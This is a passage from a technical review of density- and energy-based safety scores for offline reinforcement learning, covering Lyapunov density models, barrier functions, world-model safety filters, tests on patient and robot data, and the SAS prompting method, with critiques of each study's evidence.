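where s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. The first term counts the current pair, and the second uses the current estimate for the next one. Averaging m over starting states and first actions gives d^π. Single recorded transitions are enough for training, so the data can come from another policy. But the update evaluates m at actions that may be missing from the data, which exposes it to the same extrapolation error as a value function.

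Huang and Jiang's *Occupancy-based Policy Gradient* builds on a method that estimates the ratio of the policy's density to the data's density, working forward one time step at a time. Each recorded transition from s to s′ is weighted by the ratio at s times π(a | s)/β(a | s), where β is the behaviour policy. The ratio at s′ is the average weight of the transitions arriving there, which ordinary regression can estimate. If a new policy drifts off the road from the starting state with probability 0.2 and the old one did so with probability 0.1, each recorded drift gets a weight of 2, so the ratio at Edge after one step is 2.

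These ratios have no upper limit where data are lacking, so the method caps the policy's density at a chosen multiple of the data's before each step. It drops any density above the cap from all later steps. This is cautious when the aim is to collect non-negative rewards, but it would be incautious in a safety check because the estimate leaves out time spent in poorly covered states. A safety check should therefore also measure how much probability the cap has removed.

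### From density to energy

The usual safety score is the energy,

E(s,a) = −log ρ̂(s,a),

which is high where the estimated density is low. A tenfold drop in density adds 2.3 to it. For the five speeds with h = 5, the energy is 2.8 at 23 km/h and 7.7 at 40 km/h. The absolute value depends on the units: measuring speed in metres per second multiplies every density by 3.6 and so lowers every energy by 1.28.

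The name comes from physics, where the Boltzmann distribution gives a state of energy E a probability proportional to exp(−E). An energy-based model has the same form,

ρ̂(s,a) = exp(−E_θ(s,a)) / Z,

where a neural network computes E_θ, and Z is the integral of exp(−E_θ) over all pairs. Training lowers the energy of recorded pairs and raises the energy of artificial ones, which usually come from a slow, step-by-step sampling procedure. Calculating Z is infeasible in most problems, but ranking pairs doesn't require it. Taking logarithms gives −log ρ̂ = E_θ + log Z, and log Z is the same for every pair. Differences between energies are therefore exact log ratios of densities under the model, though a threshold found for one trained model has no meaning for another.

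This argument breaks down for conditional energies. The transition model of Fang and colleagues assigns an energy to each possible next state:

p(s′ | s,a) = exp(−E_θ(s,a,s′)) / Z(s,a).

Here the normaliser depends on the state-action pair (s,a). Training compares the recorded next state with artificial next states for the same pair, so adding any function of (s,a) to the energy leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't make energies comparable between pairs, but using a single threshold for all pairs relies on them being comparable. In practice the comparison seems to work reasonably well. On held-out HalfCheetah data, some of it corrupted with noise, the energy had a correlation of 0.79 with the model's prediction error.

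A pair is flagged if its energy exceeds a threshold τ, usually set at a percentile of the energies in the dataset. Fang and colleagues recommend the 95th percentile as a default, but their reported results use a threshold tuned for each task. With that default, 5% of pairs drawn from the data distribution exceed the threshold. In a rollout of five such pairs, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23% if the pairs are independent. The percentile sets the per-pair false-alarm rate for familiar data, but the rate of missed dangers remains unknown because the dataset may contain no dangerous pairs to test on.

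Researchers choose very different percentiles. In the systems below, the share of recorded data beyond the threshold ranges from 1% to 70%.

### Filters, penalties and constraints

Suppose the energy threshold is 8. A familiar action has an energy of 5 and an estimated value of 6, while a rare action has an energy of 12 and an estimated value of 10. A hard filter, like the density filter of Liu and colleagues, rejects the rare action regardless of its value. If no action passes, the controller needs a fallback, such as braking.

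A penalty changes the reward to

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ max(E(s,a) − τ, 0).

In the example, the rare action loses 4λ, so the policy still chooses it if λ is below 1. A large enough reward can always outweigh a penalty. Wang and colleagues raise the opposite objection, that penalising every unfamiliar action also suppresses good ones, so they penalise selectively. *Flow Actor-Critic* combines the two approaches by gradually lowering an action's value as its density falls below a threshold.

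A planner can apply the limit to a whole plan. If the energies along a plan are 5, 7 and 12, the plan satisfies a limit of 8 on their average, but its last step violates a limit of 8 on each step. A constrained Markov decision process that treats unfamiliar pairs as a cost limits only the expected total cost. Planners can also use other scores. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that optimises trajectories only where several value networks agree. In every version the planner scores predicted states, so a wrong prediction that resembles the data will pass.

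### Tests on patient data

*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies a density penalty to the treatment of patients whose hearts can't pump enough blood. A small pump supports the heart, and clinicians gradually lower its level as the patient recovers. The dataset covers 379 patients. Each state contains 12 measurements taken every ten minutes over an hour, and the action is one of eight pump levels.

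Their density estimator, the "guardian", is a Gaussian kernel estimate over the 100 nearest samples. Fitting it took 0.37 seconds. They set the threshold at the 35th percentile of the density, so roughly a third of comparable data would count as too rare. Unlike the formula above, their penalty term becomes a bonus for pairs with above-threshold density. The reward also includes a penalty for abrupt changes in pump level.

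No patient was treated by the learned policies. A digital twin, a neural network that predicts how a patient will respond, supplied all the results over simulated periods of six hours:

| Policy | Physiological reward | Abrupt changes (lower is better) | Weaning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' recorded actions | 0.557 | 1.79 | 0.053 |
| Imitation of clinicians | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.345 |
| MBPO (world model, no penalty) | 0.420 | 0.459 | 0.147 |
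| MOPO (model-uncertainty penalty) | 0.373 | 0.984 | 0.042 |
| SVR (penalty on unfamiliar actions' values) | 0.530 | 0.599 | 0.166 |
| Guardian, kernel density | 0.687 | 0.018 | 0.173 |
| Guardian, normalizing flow | 0.516 | 0.258 | 0.155 |

The physiological reward depends on blood pressure, heart rate and pulsatility, and the weaning score rewards lowering the pump level while the patient is stable. The kernel version earns the highest physiological reward, but the flow version earns slightly less than SVR, so the gain depends on the estimator. The low figure for abrupt changes is partly due to the extra penalty on them.

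This evidence concerns simulated vital signs, and the researchers also used the twin to tune their method. When they replayed the clinicians' actions in the twin, the physiological rewards were mostly higher than in the real patients' records, by up to 60%. Abiomed, which makes the pumps, helped fund the work.

The penalty itself was small. With λ = 0.005, a pair whose energy exceeds the threshold by 20 loses 0.1, while the physiological reward ranges from −2 to 2. The accompanying theorem requires

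λ = γ c C,

where c is the largest possible return and C is the rate at which the world model's error may grow with energy. If rewards stay within 2 and γ = 0.99, c is 200, so λ = 0.005 implies that C is about 0.000025. Almost all of the model's error must then fall into a separate constant, ε. An ε of just 0.01 subtracts 198 from the guaranteed return, on a scale from −200 to 200. The theorem therefore offers little support for the tuned system.

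Tumay and colleagues also tested robustness by adding noise to 80% of the transitions in a synthetic dataset. The guardian's reward fell by 0.08%, compared with 4% for MBPO and 10.6% for MOPO. However, they raised the guardian's λ from 0.005 to 0.08 for the noisy data and switched off the extra reward terms, so the test doesn't show how noise affects the guardian when its settings stay the same.

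Their 2026 successor, GORMPO, removes the bonus, scores the next state together with the action, and caps the penalty by using λ tanh(E − τ) when E is above the threshold τ. The penalty reaches 99.5% of its maximum when E exceeds τ by 3. On the pump data, the versions with a flow or a neural ODE had a higher reward than the original guardian, but no method was best on all three measures. The versions with a variational autoencoder or a diffusion model applied no penalty during training. Both estimators had been nearly as good as the best one at distinguishing real data from noisy copies, so success in that kind of test did not carry over to the rollouts.

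*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) uses nearest-neighbour distances on records of sepsis patients in intensive care. The score is the mean distance to the ten nearest pairs, and the closest 30% of the dataset receives no penalty. For the rest, dividing the excess distance by a typical spread gives a number U. The penalty grows faster than U, from 1.25 times a base weight at U = 1 to 6.8 times at U = 4.

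Wanjari added this penalty to implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns values only from recorded actions. The penalties can therefore be computed and stored in a table before training, so the method needs very little computation. The table contains only recorded state-action pairs, so the method discourages rare recorded actions but does not penalise unseen ones. Wanjari's proof of pessimism does not cover this version, because it relies on subtracting a multiple of the distance to the nearest recorded pair, which is zero for any pair in the table.

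On the sepsis data, the penalised policy matched clinicians' choices in 64.2% of cases overall, against 68.7% for plain IQL, but near the end of treatment it matched them in 86.4%, against 75.0%. Its doses were further from the clinicians' doses. Wanjari reports a higher estimated value than for the clinicians' actions, but this estimate comes from the learned value function, which the penalty is meant to correct. Agreement with clinicians includes agreement on patients who died, and none of these measures shows whether more patients would survive.

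### Tests on simulated robots

The robot experiments use D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Falling ends a run in Hopper and in Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, so the scores reflect failures indirectly. The main results are returns, with no separate measure of harm or count of falls.

Wanjari's penalty raised the Hopper score from 80.1 to 98.9 on data from a partly trained agent. IQL's results varied widely over five seeds, so this gain is about 1.9 standard errors. The changes on HalfCheetah (−1.2) and Walker2d (+1.9) were well within the noise.

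Fang and colleagues designed their energy-based transition model for movements with sudden changes, such as a foot hitting the ground. Ordinary networks tend to average the outcomes on either side of such a change and may predict a state that can't occur. Their method learns to compress the recorded next states, then perturbs the compressed versions to create plausible-looking artificial ones. Telling these apart from real states is harder than rejecting random noise, so the model learns a sharper boundary around the data. To make a prediction, the model starts from a rough guess and moves it towards lower energy in dozens of small steps, which takes five to six times as long as an ordinary network takes.

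The method averaged 80.8 over 12 datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE, a strong method that penalises disagreement between world models. The MOBILE figure comes from its own paper, and the difference is too small to show that energy is the better signal.

### Density or disagreement between models?

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere, so the amount of disagreement can also serve as a safety score.

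The guardian paper argues for density on the grounds that uncertainty penalties treat noise in the environment and lack of data alike. Suppose five models all predict a blood pressure of 70 with a standard deviation of 8, because similar patients vary that much. More data wouldn't reduce this spread, and penalising it would discourage a well-understood treatment. Density depends only on how many similar cases the dataset contains. The results on pump data fit this explanation, since MOPO did worse than MBPO, which has no penalty.

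The objection applies to some uncertainty scores much more than others. MOPO's penalty is the largest standard deviation predicted by any member of the ensemble (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024, *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning*). In the blood-pressure example this is 8, although the models agree perfectly. If they instead predicted 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, each with a standard deviation of 2, MOPO's penalty would fall to 2, even though the standard deviation between their predictions would be 14. Tumay and colleagues criticise MOReL on the same grounds, but it penalises disagreement between predictions (*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*). *Exploiting Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Unseen State Augmentations* (2023) compared both kinds of score and found that the disagreement measures worked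 well overall.

Results on the usual robot benchmarks can't settle the question of noise because, as Benechehab and colleagues point out, D4RL's locomotion tasks are deterministic. All model error there comes from limited data or an unsuitable model. They also got better results from a single, well-calibrated model than from ensembles, which suggests that accurate uncertainty estimates matter more than having several models.

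Supporters of ensembles can reply that disagreement depends on the predictions themselves, while density depends only on the data nearby. In the braking example, five models built on the squared law may agree closely at 100 km/h and be right, so the density score would give a false alarm. But five straight-line models would also agree closely and all be wrong, and only the density score would give a warning.

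*A Simple Unified Uncertainty-Guided Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a variational autoencoder instead of an ensemble because a density model can be added to any algorithm, while ensemble scores require an ensemble-based algorithm from the start of training. The scale of ensemble disagreement also varies from task to task, so *UNIQ* (2026) rescales it by conformal calibration, which uses held-out data to set a cut-off with a known error rate. Like a percentile threshold, that rate holds only for new data that resemble the held-out data.

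The clearest comparison comes from the GORMPO experiments of Tumay and colleagues, who removed 22% to 27.5% of the samples from D4RL datasets to make them sparser. They added density penalties to MBPO, which has no uncertainty penalty, and to MOBILE:

| Task | MBPO | MBPO with best density penalty | MOBILE | MOBILE with best density penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 63.7 | 89.9 | 104.0 | 106.0 |
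| Hopper | 4.8 | 14.1 | 95.2 | 113.0 |
| Walker2d | 3.2 | 10.1 | 116.0 | 118.0 |

A density penalty improved MBPO's score on HalfCheetah, but MBPO still did poorly on the other two tasks, where MOBILE did well without the penalty. MOBILE's gain on Hopper is uncertain because there were only three seeds, and MOBILE's mean of 95.2 and standard deviation of 24.5 could come from two good runs and one poor one. The diffusion model was among the best estimators on Hopper, even though it was the worst at detecting unfamiliar pairs. Tumay and colleagues suggest that its penalty was close to the maximum almost everywhere, in which case it carried little information about density. A density penalty can also lower scores. With a neural ODE, MOBILE's score on Walker2d fell from 116.0 to 49.2.

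Fang and colleagues combine the two signals because, they argue, disagreement reliably indicates error only near the data. Their method penalises disagreement about values where the energy cut-off does not end a rollout. The full method scored an average of 92.2 over three datasets, compared with 85.5 without the energy cut-off and 63.4 without the disagreement penalty.

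## Why is it not enough to check density one step at a time?

The density of a state-action pair does not measure where the action leads. An action can be common in the data and still take the system to a state where every further action is rare. A one-step check may not detect this until the system is already in that state and has no common action left.

The action constraints of most offline methods have the same weakness. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes constraints that require actions to have a high density under the behaviour policy from looser ones that allow any action that policy might take. Neither kind depends on what happens after the action.

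### A trap on a line

*Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) constructs an example of such a trap, and a small version of it is easy to solve by hand. An agent starts at position 0 on a line of whole numbers. Its action is the signed distance it moves, and its reward is the same number, so a step to the right earns 1 and a step to the left loses 1.

Five state-action pairs each make up a sixth of the data: stepping left from 0, stepping right from 0, stepping left from −1, staying at −2, and stepping right from 1. The last sixth comes from position 2, where the data are spread evenly over 100 actions, from staying put to jumping 99 places to the right. The first five pairs each have an energy of −log(1/6) = 1.79, and each pair at position 2 has an energy of −log(1/600) = 6.40.

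Suppose a planner looks two steps ahead and accepts only pairs with an energy of at most 1.8. From 0, the best plan that passes is to go right twice. After the first step the agent is at 1, where no two-step plan passes. The only recorded action there leads to 2, so turning back is ruled out too. A three-step planner would have detected the trap from 0, but a corridor one step longer would trap that planner too. Kang and colleagues proved that such a dataset exists for every finite horizon, even if the planner knows the true dynamics and densities.

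The individual actions at position 2 are rare, but the position itself accounts for as much of the data as −2, −1 or 1, so a check on the density of states alone would not flag it.

### Lyapunov functions and control-invariant sets

Control theory has an older tool for looking ahead indefinitely, the Lyapunov function. Friction can only reduce the total energy of a ball in a bowl, so a ball released from rest never climbs above its starting height. A Lyapunov function generalises this idea by assigning every state a number that is zero at an equilibrium, is positive elsewhere, and never rises as the system moves. For a system with actions, a control Lyapunov function requires only that in each state some action keeps the number from rising.

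The states with a value of at most c therefore form a control-invariant set, meaning a set that suitable actions can keep the system inside forever. The braking car from earlier shows why this is a stronger requirement than being safe now. At 100 km/h the car needs 48 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall and can't steer away, it has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. So the states in which the car is not touching the wall do not form a control-invariant set, but the states in which the wall is at least one stopping distance away do.

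Such sets are hard to find. In *Finding Control Invariant Sets via Lipschitz Constants of Linear Programs*, Vahs, Han and Tumova (2024) call the problem notoriously difficult when the controls have limits, as brakes do.

### The Lyapunov density model

Kang and colleagues combined the two ideas, replacing the equilibrium with the data distribution μ. Kang's plain-language account, *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (2022), explains that this approach aims to keep a learned controller in the region where its predictions are reliable, whereas most earlier work on safety-critical control aimed to protect the physical system.

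Let f(s,a) be the next state in a deterministic system, and let E(s,a) = −log μ(s,a). A continuous function G(s,a) is a Lyapunov density model if it meets two conditions for every state-action pair:

1. Some next action a′ satisfies G(f(s,a), a′) ≤ G(s,a).
2. G(s,a) ≥ E(s,a).

The main theorem is that the system can stay forever in the sub-level set of G, which contains all pairs with G(s,a) ≤ τ, and that no pair in this set has an energy above τ. If the current pair is in the set, condition 1 provides a next action for which G is no higher, so the next pair is also in the set. The same argument applies to every later step. Condition 2 then gives E ≤ G ≤ τ at each step.

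The two conditions alone do not make G useful. A constant function that is at least as large as every energy satisfies both, but below that constant its sub-level sets are empty. The useful choice is the function with the largest possible sub-level sets, which is

G(s₀,a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of max over t ≥ 0 of E(s_t,a_t).

This is the highest energy the system must meet from the pair (s₀,a₀) onward, if controlled as well as possible. The highest energy on a path is either the first one or the highest of the rest, so G satisfies

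G(s,a) = max{E(s,a), min_{a′} G(f(s,a), a′)}.

Starting with G = E and repeatedly applying the right-hand side gives the solution, much as Q-learning does for rewards. But a value function adds up rewards, so later gains can offset an early loss, whereas G depends only on the worst moment.

On the line, two backups are enough for the warning to reach the start:

| Position and action | Energy | G after one backup | G after two backups |
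|---|---|---|---|
| 0, left | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 0, right | 1.79 | 1.79 | 6.40 |
| 1, right | 1.79 | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| 2, stay | 6.40 | 6.40 | 6.40 |

The two first moves have the same energy, so density cannot distinguish them, but G can. With a limit of 1.8 on G, the agent moves left to −2, where it can stay forever.

Kang and colleagues also use a discounted version of the backup,

max{E(s,a), γ min_{a′} G(f(s,a), a′)},

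because it makes the error analysis easier. With γ = 0.9, the trap's energy counts as 0.81 × 6.40 = 5.18 from the starting position. With γ = 0.5 it counts as 1.60, which is less than the energy of the first step, and the warning disappears. They describe the discount as treating distant densities as lower than they really are. That is true only of densities above 1, whose energies are negative. For densities below 1 and for all probabilities, the discount makes distant dangers look milder. Whether a density is above 1 depends on the units of measurement, so the discounted G can rank pairs differently if the units change.

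Han and colleagues, whose 2026 test-time method builds on this model, state the decrease condition with a discount: G(s,a) ≥ γ E[min_{a′} G(s′,a′)], where E[·] is the average over random next states. G can therefore grow by a factor of 1/γ at every step. With γ = 0.99 it can nearly triple over 100 steps, so the condition no longer guarantees that sub-level sets are invariant. The average can also stay low despite a small chance of disaster. For example, a 1% chance of an energy of 100 and a 99% chance of an energy of 2 average to about 3.

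How much of the high-density region lies in the invariant set depends on the policy that collected the data. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-variable system that spirals outwards unless something controls it. In one dataset, the actions are random and centred on zero. Small actions are therefore the most common, but they let the system spiral outwards, so the invariant set for a high density level is tiny. In another dataset, the actions come from a noisy stabilising controller, and the invariant set keeps most of the high-density region.

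### Learning the function from data

For that system, Kang and colleagues calculated G exactly on a grid of about 4.1 million cells, which took about a minute on a laptop. A grid is infeasible for a robot with a dozen state variables, so they also developed a version that uses neural networks.

A normalizing flow first learns the density of the dataset and gives every recorded pair an energy. Two more networks then train together. One estimates G, and the other is a policy π that tries to choose the action with the lowest G in each state. For each recorded transition from s to s′, training moves G(s,a) towards

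max{E(s,a), γ G(s′, π(s′))}.

The recorded next state takes the place of a dynamics model, so nobody has to know or learn the dynamics for this step.

But the action π(s′) may be missing from the data, so G can suffer the same extrapolation error as a value function, except that the minimum selects underestimates rather than overestimates. These underestimates make unfamiliar actions look familiar. To counter this, Kang and colleagues trained two copies of G and used the higher estimate in each target. They also added a term from conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions. They reversed the term's sign so that it raises G for actions drawn at random or from the policy.

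### How errors enter the guarantee

The theorem assumes an exact G. For a learned one, Kang and colleagues bound the average error over the data distribution. Let ε be the largest average error that any round of training leaves when fitting its targets. After many rounds, the bound is

R ε / (1 − γ),

where R, the recoverability constant, is the largest factor by which density can rise along any path from a recorded pair. On the line, R = 100, because the agent can jump from position 2 back to 0, where both recorded actions have 100 times the density. With γ = 0.99, an ε of just 0.001 gives a bound of 10, more than twice the gap between the two energies in the example.

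R appears to be defined backwards. It measures how far density can rise along a trajectory, but the proof replaces the density of a starting pair with the density of a pair reached later, which requires a limit on how far density can fall. Suppose one pair makes up 99.9% of the data and always leads to a second pair, which makes up the other 0.1% and repeats forever. Density never rises, so R = 1. If every round of training overestimates the second pair's value by 1, the average fitting error is 0.001, and with γ = 0.9 the bound is 0.01. But each backup passes the overestimate on to the first pair, so the average error is about 0.9 or more.

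The argument works if R is instead a concentrability coefficient for the pairs that the system can reach from the data. In this example the coefficient is 1,000, and the bound becomes 10. So the coverage problem that affects value functions also affects the safety function.

A further result, which inherits the problem with R, concerns individual trajectories. Suppose the estimated G of the first pair is at most τ = −log c, and the energy estimate is never wrong by more than ε_p. Then for every later step t there is a sequence of actions that keeps the true energy at that step below

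γ^(−t) [τ + R ε exp(ε_p) / (c(1 − γ))] + ε_p.

Dividing by c turns an average error into an error at a single pair. A pair that makes up a thousandth of the data can be off by 1,000 times the average, so the guarantee is weakest for rare pairs. The discount also weakens the guarantee over time. With γ = 0.99 and no other errors, a limit of 1.79 grows to 4.9 after 100 steps and to more than 270 after 500. Setting γ to 1 avoids this growth, but the corresponding bound needs an extra assumption, for example that the system settles into a region where G and E nearly agree.

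### The hopper, lunar lander and glucose experiments

Kang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks:

| Task | State variables | Action variables | Recorded transitions | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 12 | 3 | 8.5 million | Noisy experts hopping forwards, backwards or stopping |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 2 | 1.65 million | Noisy experts landing in different places |
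| Blood glucose | 2 | 1 | 1 million | A standard feedback controller that doses insulin |

The hopper had to reach one of five positions, and the lander one of two landing pads. The glucose controller had to keep a patient's level near 140, the middle of a safe range from 100 to 180. These goals differ from run to run or from what the data show, so copying recorded actions would not have been enough for the first two tasks.

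At each step, a planner drew 1,024 random actions (8,000 for the lander), discarded those that broke the constraint, and used a learned dynamics model to choose the best of the rest. The constraint limited either G, the energy E, or the disagreement between five dynamics models, and some runs had no constraint. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable action exists, and random sampling may miss it, so a backup policy trained to satisfy the constraint took over when no action passed.

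Over five random seeds, with the best threshold for each method, the limit on G gave the highest median reward on all three tasks. The density and disagreement limits also helped, but less, and the unconstrained planner rarely succeeded.

With a very loose limit on G, the hopper fell over because the planner exploited errors in the dynamics model. With a medium limit, it hopped to its target. With the strictest limit, it stood still, which is familiar behaviour but does not complete the task. Finding the best limit took trial runs in the simulator.

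The advantage over density is less clear because the planner looked only one step ahead in all three tasks, so the density constraint could not detect trouble further on. Kang and colleagues mention that such planners typically look 10 or 20 steps ahead. The line example proves that the density constraint can still fail with a longer horizon, but the experiments do not show how often that would have happened on these tasks.

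The score also included information about failures. In the hopper and lunar lander data, Kang and colleagues relabelled the points where a run had ended early, such as falls and crashes, with a density value three standard deviations below the lowest in the dataset. The density baseline used the flow's output directly, so it apparently did not include this information. Part of G's advantage may therefore come from the failure labels.

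The glucose task had no such relabelling, so it gives a cleaner comparison, but it is also by far the smallest problem. Its discount factor of 0.9 reduces an energy 20 steps ahead to 12% of its value, so this result provides little evidence about long-range foresight.

### In-distribution barrier functions

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, pursued the same goal with a different tool. A control barrier function B(s) is positive inside a safe set and negative outside it, and its rate of change must satisfy

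dB/dt ≥ −α B(s)

for some constant α (the general definition allows other increasing functions of B). If B is a robot's distance to a wall in metres and α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 5 m/s from 5 metres away and at up to 1 m/s from 1 metre away. At the wall it must stop. If some action always satisfies this condition, the safe set is control-invariant. A filter can then take the action that any controller proposes and replace it with the closest one that satisfies the condition.

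The method learns B from safe demonstrations alone. It first trains an imitation model that gives a density for each action in each recorded state. It then draws random actions, keeps those with a density below a threshold, and uses a dynamics model to predict the state each would lead to after one step. Training makes B positive at recorded states and negative at these predicted states, and enforces the barrier condition along recorded actions. To work from camera images, the method first compresses them into a few numbers and learns the dynamics of those numbers.

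Unlike G, which covers every density level at once, B has a single boundary that depends on the chosen threshold. The method also has no backup to carry a warning back from distant states. Instead, it assumes that no demonstration contains a state from which failure is already unavoidable. A recording of the car 30 metres from the wall at 100 km/h would violate this assumption even if it ended before the crash. Castañeda and colleagues point out that training enforces the conditions only at a finite set of points, so the learned function does not guarantee invariance.

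They tested the filter on a robot crossing a room with an obstacle and on a car in a corridor. The controllers being filtered simply headed for the goal or drove straight ahead. The table gives the share of time in collision (for the robot, this includes time outside the room) and the total size of the filter's corrections:

| Filter | Robot: time in collision | Robot: corrections | Car: time in collision | Car: corrections |
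|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |
| Action density, loosest threshold | 35.6% | 86 | 21.9% | 714 |
| Action density, strictest threshold | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Model disagreement, strictest threshold | 43.9% | 150 | 78.7% | 29 |

The barrier function resulted in fewer collisions than the strictest density filter and made much smaller corrections, even though it worked from images while the density filter had access to the true state. However, the density and disagreement filters let the original action through unchanged when none of 200 sampled actions passed, so a fallback such as braking might have prevented some of their collisions.

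*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) later retested the method on two navigation tasks and two simulated robots with speed limits, and reported much less favourable results. In one navigation task, the method reduced collisions from 21.8% to 3.4% of runs for an imitation controller, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96.2% to 9.6%. With a simple hand-designed controller, every run ended in a collision. On the robots, where cost measures speed-limit violations, the method raised the average cost over five controllers from 1.49 to 5.1 for the swimmer and from 0.74 to 2.23 for the hopper.

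Tabbara and Sibai attribute the poor navigation result to training trajectories that lie close together. An unusual action from one trajectory can lead to a state that another trajectory visits, so the same region receives both labels. Results also depended heavily on the density threshold, and a bad choice could produce a function with the same value everywhere. They kept most training settings the same for all methods, which may have put the in-distribution method at a disadvantage, since they found that it often needed its other settings adjusted too.

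The paper's method trains on states labelled safe or unsafe and also lowers B at states that random actions would reach. It reduced the average cost to 0.59 for the swimmer and 0.31 for the hopper. With the labels alone, the swimmer's average cost was 2.34.

### Looking ahead with a world model

Filters that use a world model to look ahead can also give wrong results when the model's predictions are wrong but resemble the training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car entering a forbidden zone that the training data barely cover. The model predicted that the car would suddenly appear somewhere safe.

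Their filter therefore scores the transition, meaning the current state and action together. The score is the disagreement between several models minus the noise that each model predicts. A backup much like the one for G then finds the worst future moment under the best available actions, counting both recognised failures and transitions with too much disagreement as bad.

Seo and colleagues tested how well each score separated safe from unsafe states when the training data contained no failures. The average of the accuracies on the two groups was 77% for the density of predicted states alone, 92% for the density of state and action together, and 94% for disagreement. For low-dimensional problems like this one, including the action mattered far more than the choice between density and disagreement.

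They also tested a robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, with 1,000 random starting positions. Without a filter, 41% of attempts failed. A filter trained only on successes, which treats every failure as out-of-distribution as Kang and colleagues and Castañeda and colleagues do, reduced this to 28%. Two filters that combined known failures with an out-of-distribution score reduced it further, to 24% when the score used density and 20% when it used disagreement. These two filters also left more attempts unfinished, 10% and 8% compared with 1%.

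A simpler approach steers the robot back towards its demonstrations. *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) uses compressed camera images to measure the distance from the current state to the nearest expert state. If the distance is too large, it adjusts the planned actions to bring the predicted future state closer to the expert data. Success rates rose on all five simulated tasks, including from 68% to 85% on one and from 27% to 39% on another. The correction begins only after the robot has drifted, so it may come too late in a trap like the one on the line. The dynamics model that predicts future states also learned from the robot's own trial runs, including failed ones, which an offline method for a dangerous task could not collect.

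Filters also change the distribution they are meant to preserve. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) studies robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. When a filter overrides an action to avoid a collision, the robot can end up outside the distribution of its demonstrations. The paper proposes collecting more diverse demonstrations so that the policy can cope with interventions. *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead adjusts the filter during operation, using estimates of the world model's prediction error. This adjustment improved safety in simulation and on real robots, but it reacts to errors as they appear and has no formal guarantee.

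## Can the score make an already trained agent safer?

Han and colleagues' Self-Alignment for Safety (SAS) applies the energy score to a trained agent without changing its parameters, whereas the safety functions in the previous section all need their own training. The agent generates several imagined episodes and selects one by its energy. It then starts the real episode with part of the selected episode in its memory as an example to follow.

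SAS reduced average cost by about a sixth on twelve simulated navigation tasks. A randomly chosen example achieved about half that reduction, and most episodes still involved some cost. The theory has serious gaps, and its safety guarantee is far too optimistic.

### Agents that read their own history

SAS needs an agent that responds to examples. It uses the Decision Transformer, which treats control as a prediction problem. The network reads the most recent states and actions, together with a number called the return-to-go, and predicts the next action. The return-to-go is the total reward from the current step to the end of the episode:

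R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T.

In training, the return-to-go comes from the recorded episode, so the network learns which actions tend to precede high or low returns. In use, someone chooses a target return, and the system subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives. With a target of 100 and a first reward of 3, the next return-to-go is 97.

Liu, Guo and colleagues extended the idea to costs in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). As *CORMA* (2026) explains, their network also takes a cost-to-go as input, which starts at the safety budget and falls with each cost. One trained network can therefore work with different budgets.

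The budget is only an input, though, and nothing forces the network to stay within it. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) argues that such networks treat the reward target and the cost budget alike, although the target is flexible and the budget should be a firm limit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that asking for a high return and a low cost is unreliable when few recorded episodes achieve both.

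SAS works with either network. Han and colleagues add a decoder that predicts the next state, so the transformer can serve as its own world model and generate rollouts without a simulator.

### How SAS chooses an example

With the default settings, the procedure has five steps:

1. From the real starting state, the agent imagines five rollouts.
2. It calculates the energy E(s,a) = −log ρ̂^π(s,a) of every pair, where ρ̂^π is the occupancy estimated from imagined rollouts over three steps.
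3. It keeps the rollout whose highest energy is lowest and cuts out the five pairs that end at the highest-energy step. This segment becomes a first prompt.
4. With that prompt in memory, it imagines five more rollouts and counts the steps at which a function called G_SAS does not increase.
5. It keeps the rollout with the highest count, again cuts out the five pairs ending at the highest-energy step, and uses them as the prompt for the real episode.

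Suppose one rollout has energies of 3, 4, 9 and 3, and another has 5, 6, 6 and 5. The first has the lower average, but the third step of SAS picks the second because its worst energy is 6, compared with 9 for the first.

The choice of segment is odd because Han and colleagues describe it as safe, yet it ends at the least familiar moment of the chosen rollout. The final prompt also comes from a rollout selected only by its count in step 4, so nothing directly limits its energy.

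It is also unclear how long a prompt can influence the agent. The plain Decision Transformer processes 20 steps at a time, while a navigation episode lasts 1,000 steps. If the window slides forward, the prompt is gone after the first 20 steps and affects later decisions only through the path it started the agent on.

Han and colleagues explain prompting as a form of Bayesian inference. The transformer has learned from many experts with different skills, and the prompt is evidence about which of them to imitate. Compared with the policy θ* that produced the prompt, another policy θ has its weight multiplied by

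p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*).

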